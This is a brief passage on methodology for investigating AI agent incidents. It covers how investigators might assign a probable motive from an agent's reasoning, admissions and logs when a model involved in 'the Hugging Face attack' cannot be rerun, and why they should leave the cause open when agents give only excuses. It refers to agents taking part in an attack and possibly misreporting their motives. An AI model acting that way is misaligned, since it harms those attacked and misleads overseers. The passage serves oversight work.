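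When reruns are impossible, as they were for the main model in the Hugging Face attack, investigators may have to rely on the model's reasoning to determine its motive. They can still report a probable cause if the agents made clear admissions, the logs support the agents' account of events, and the investigators state the rates they assumed. If the agents only gave an excuse, however often they repeated it, investigators should report what the agents wrote and leave the cause open.
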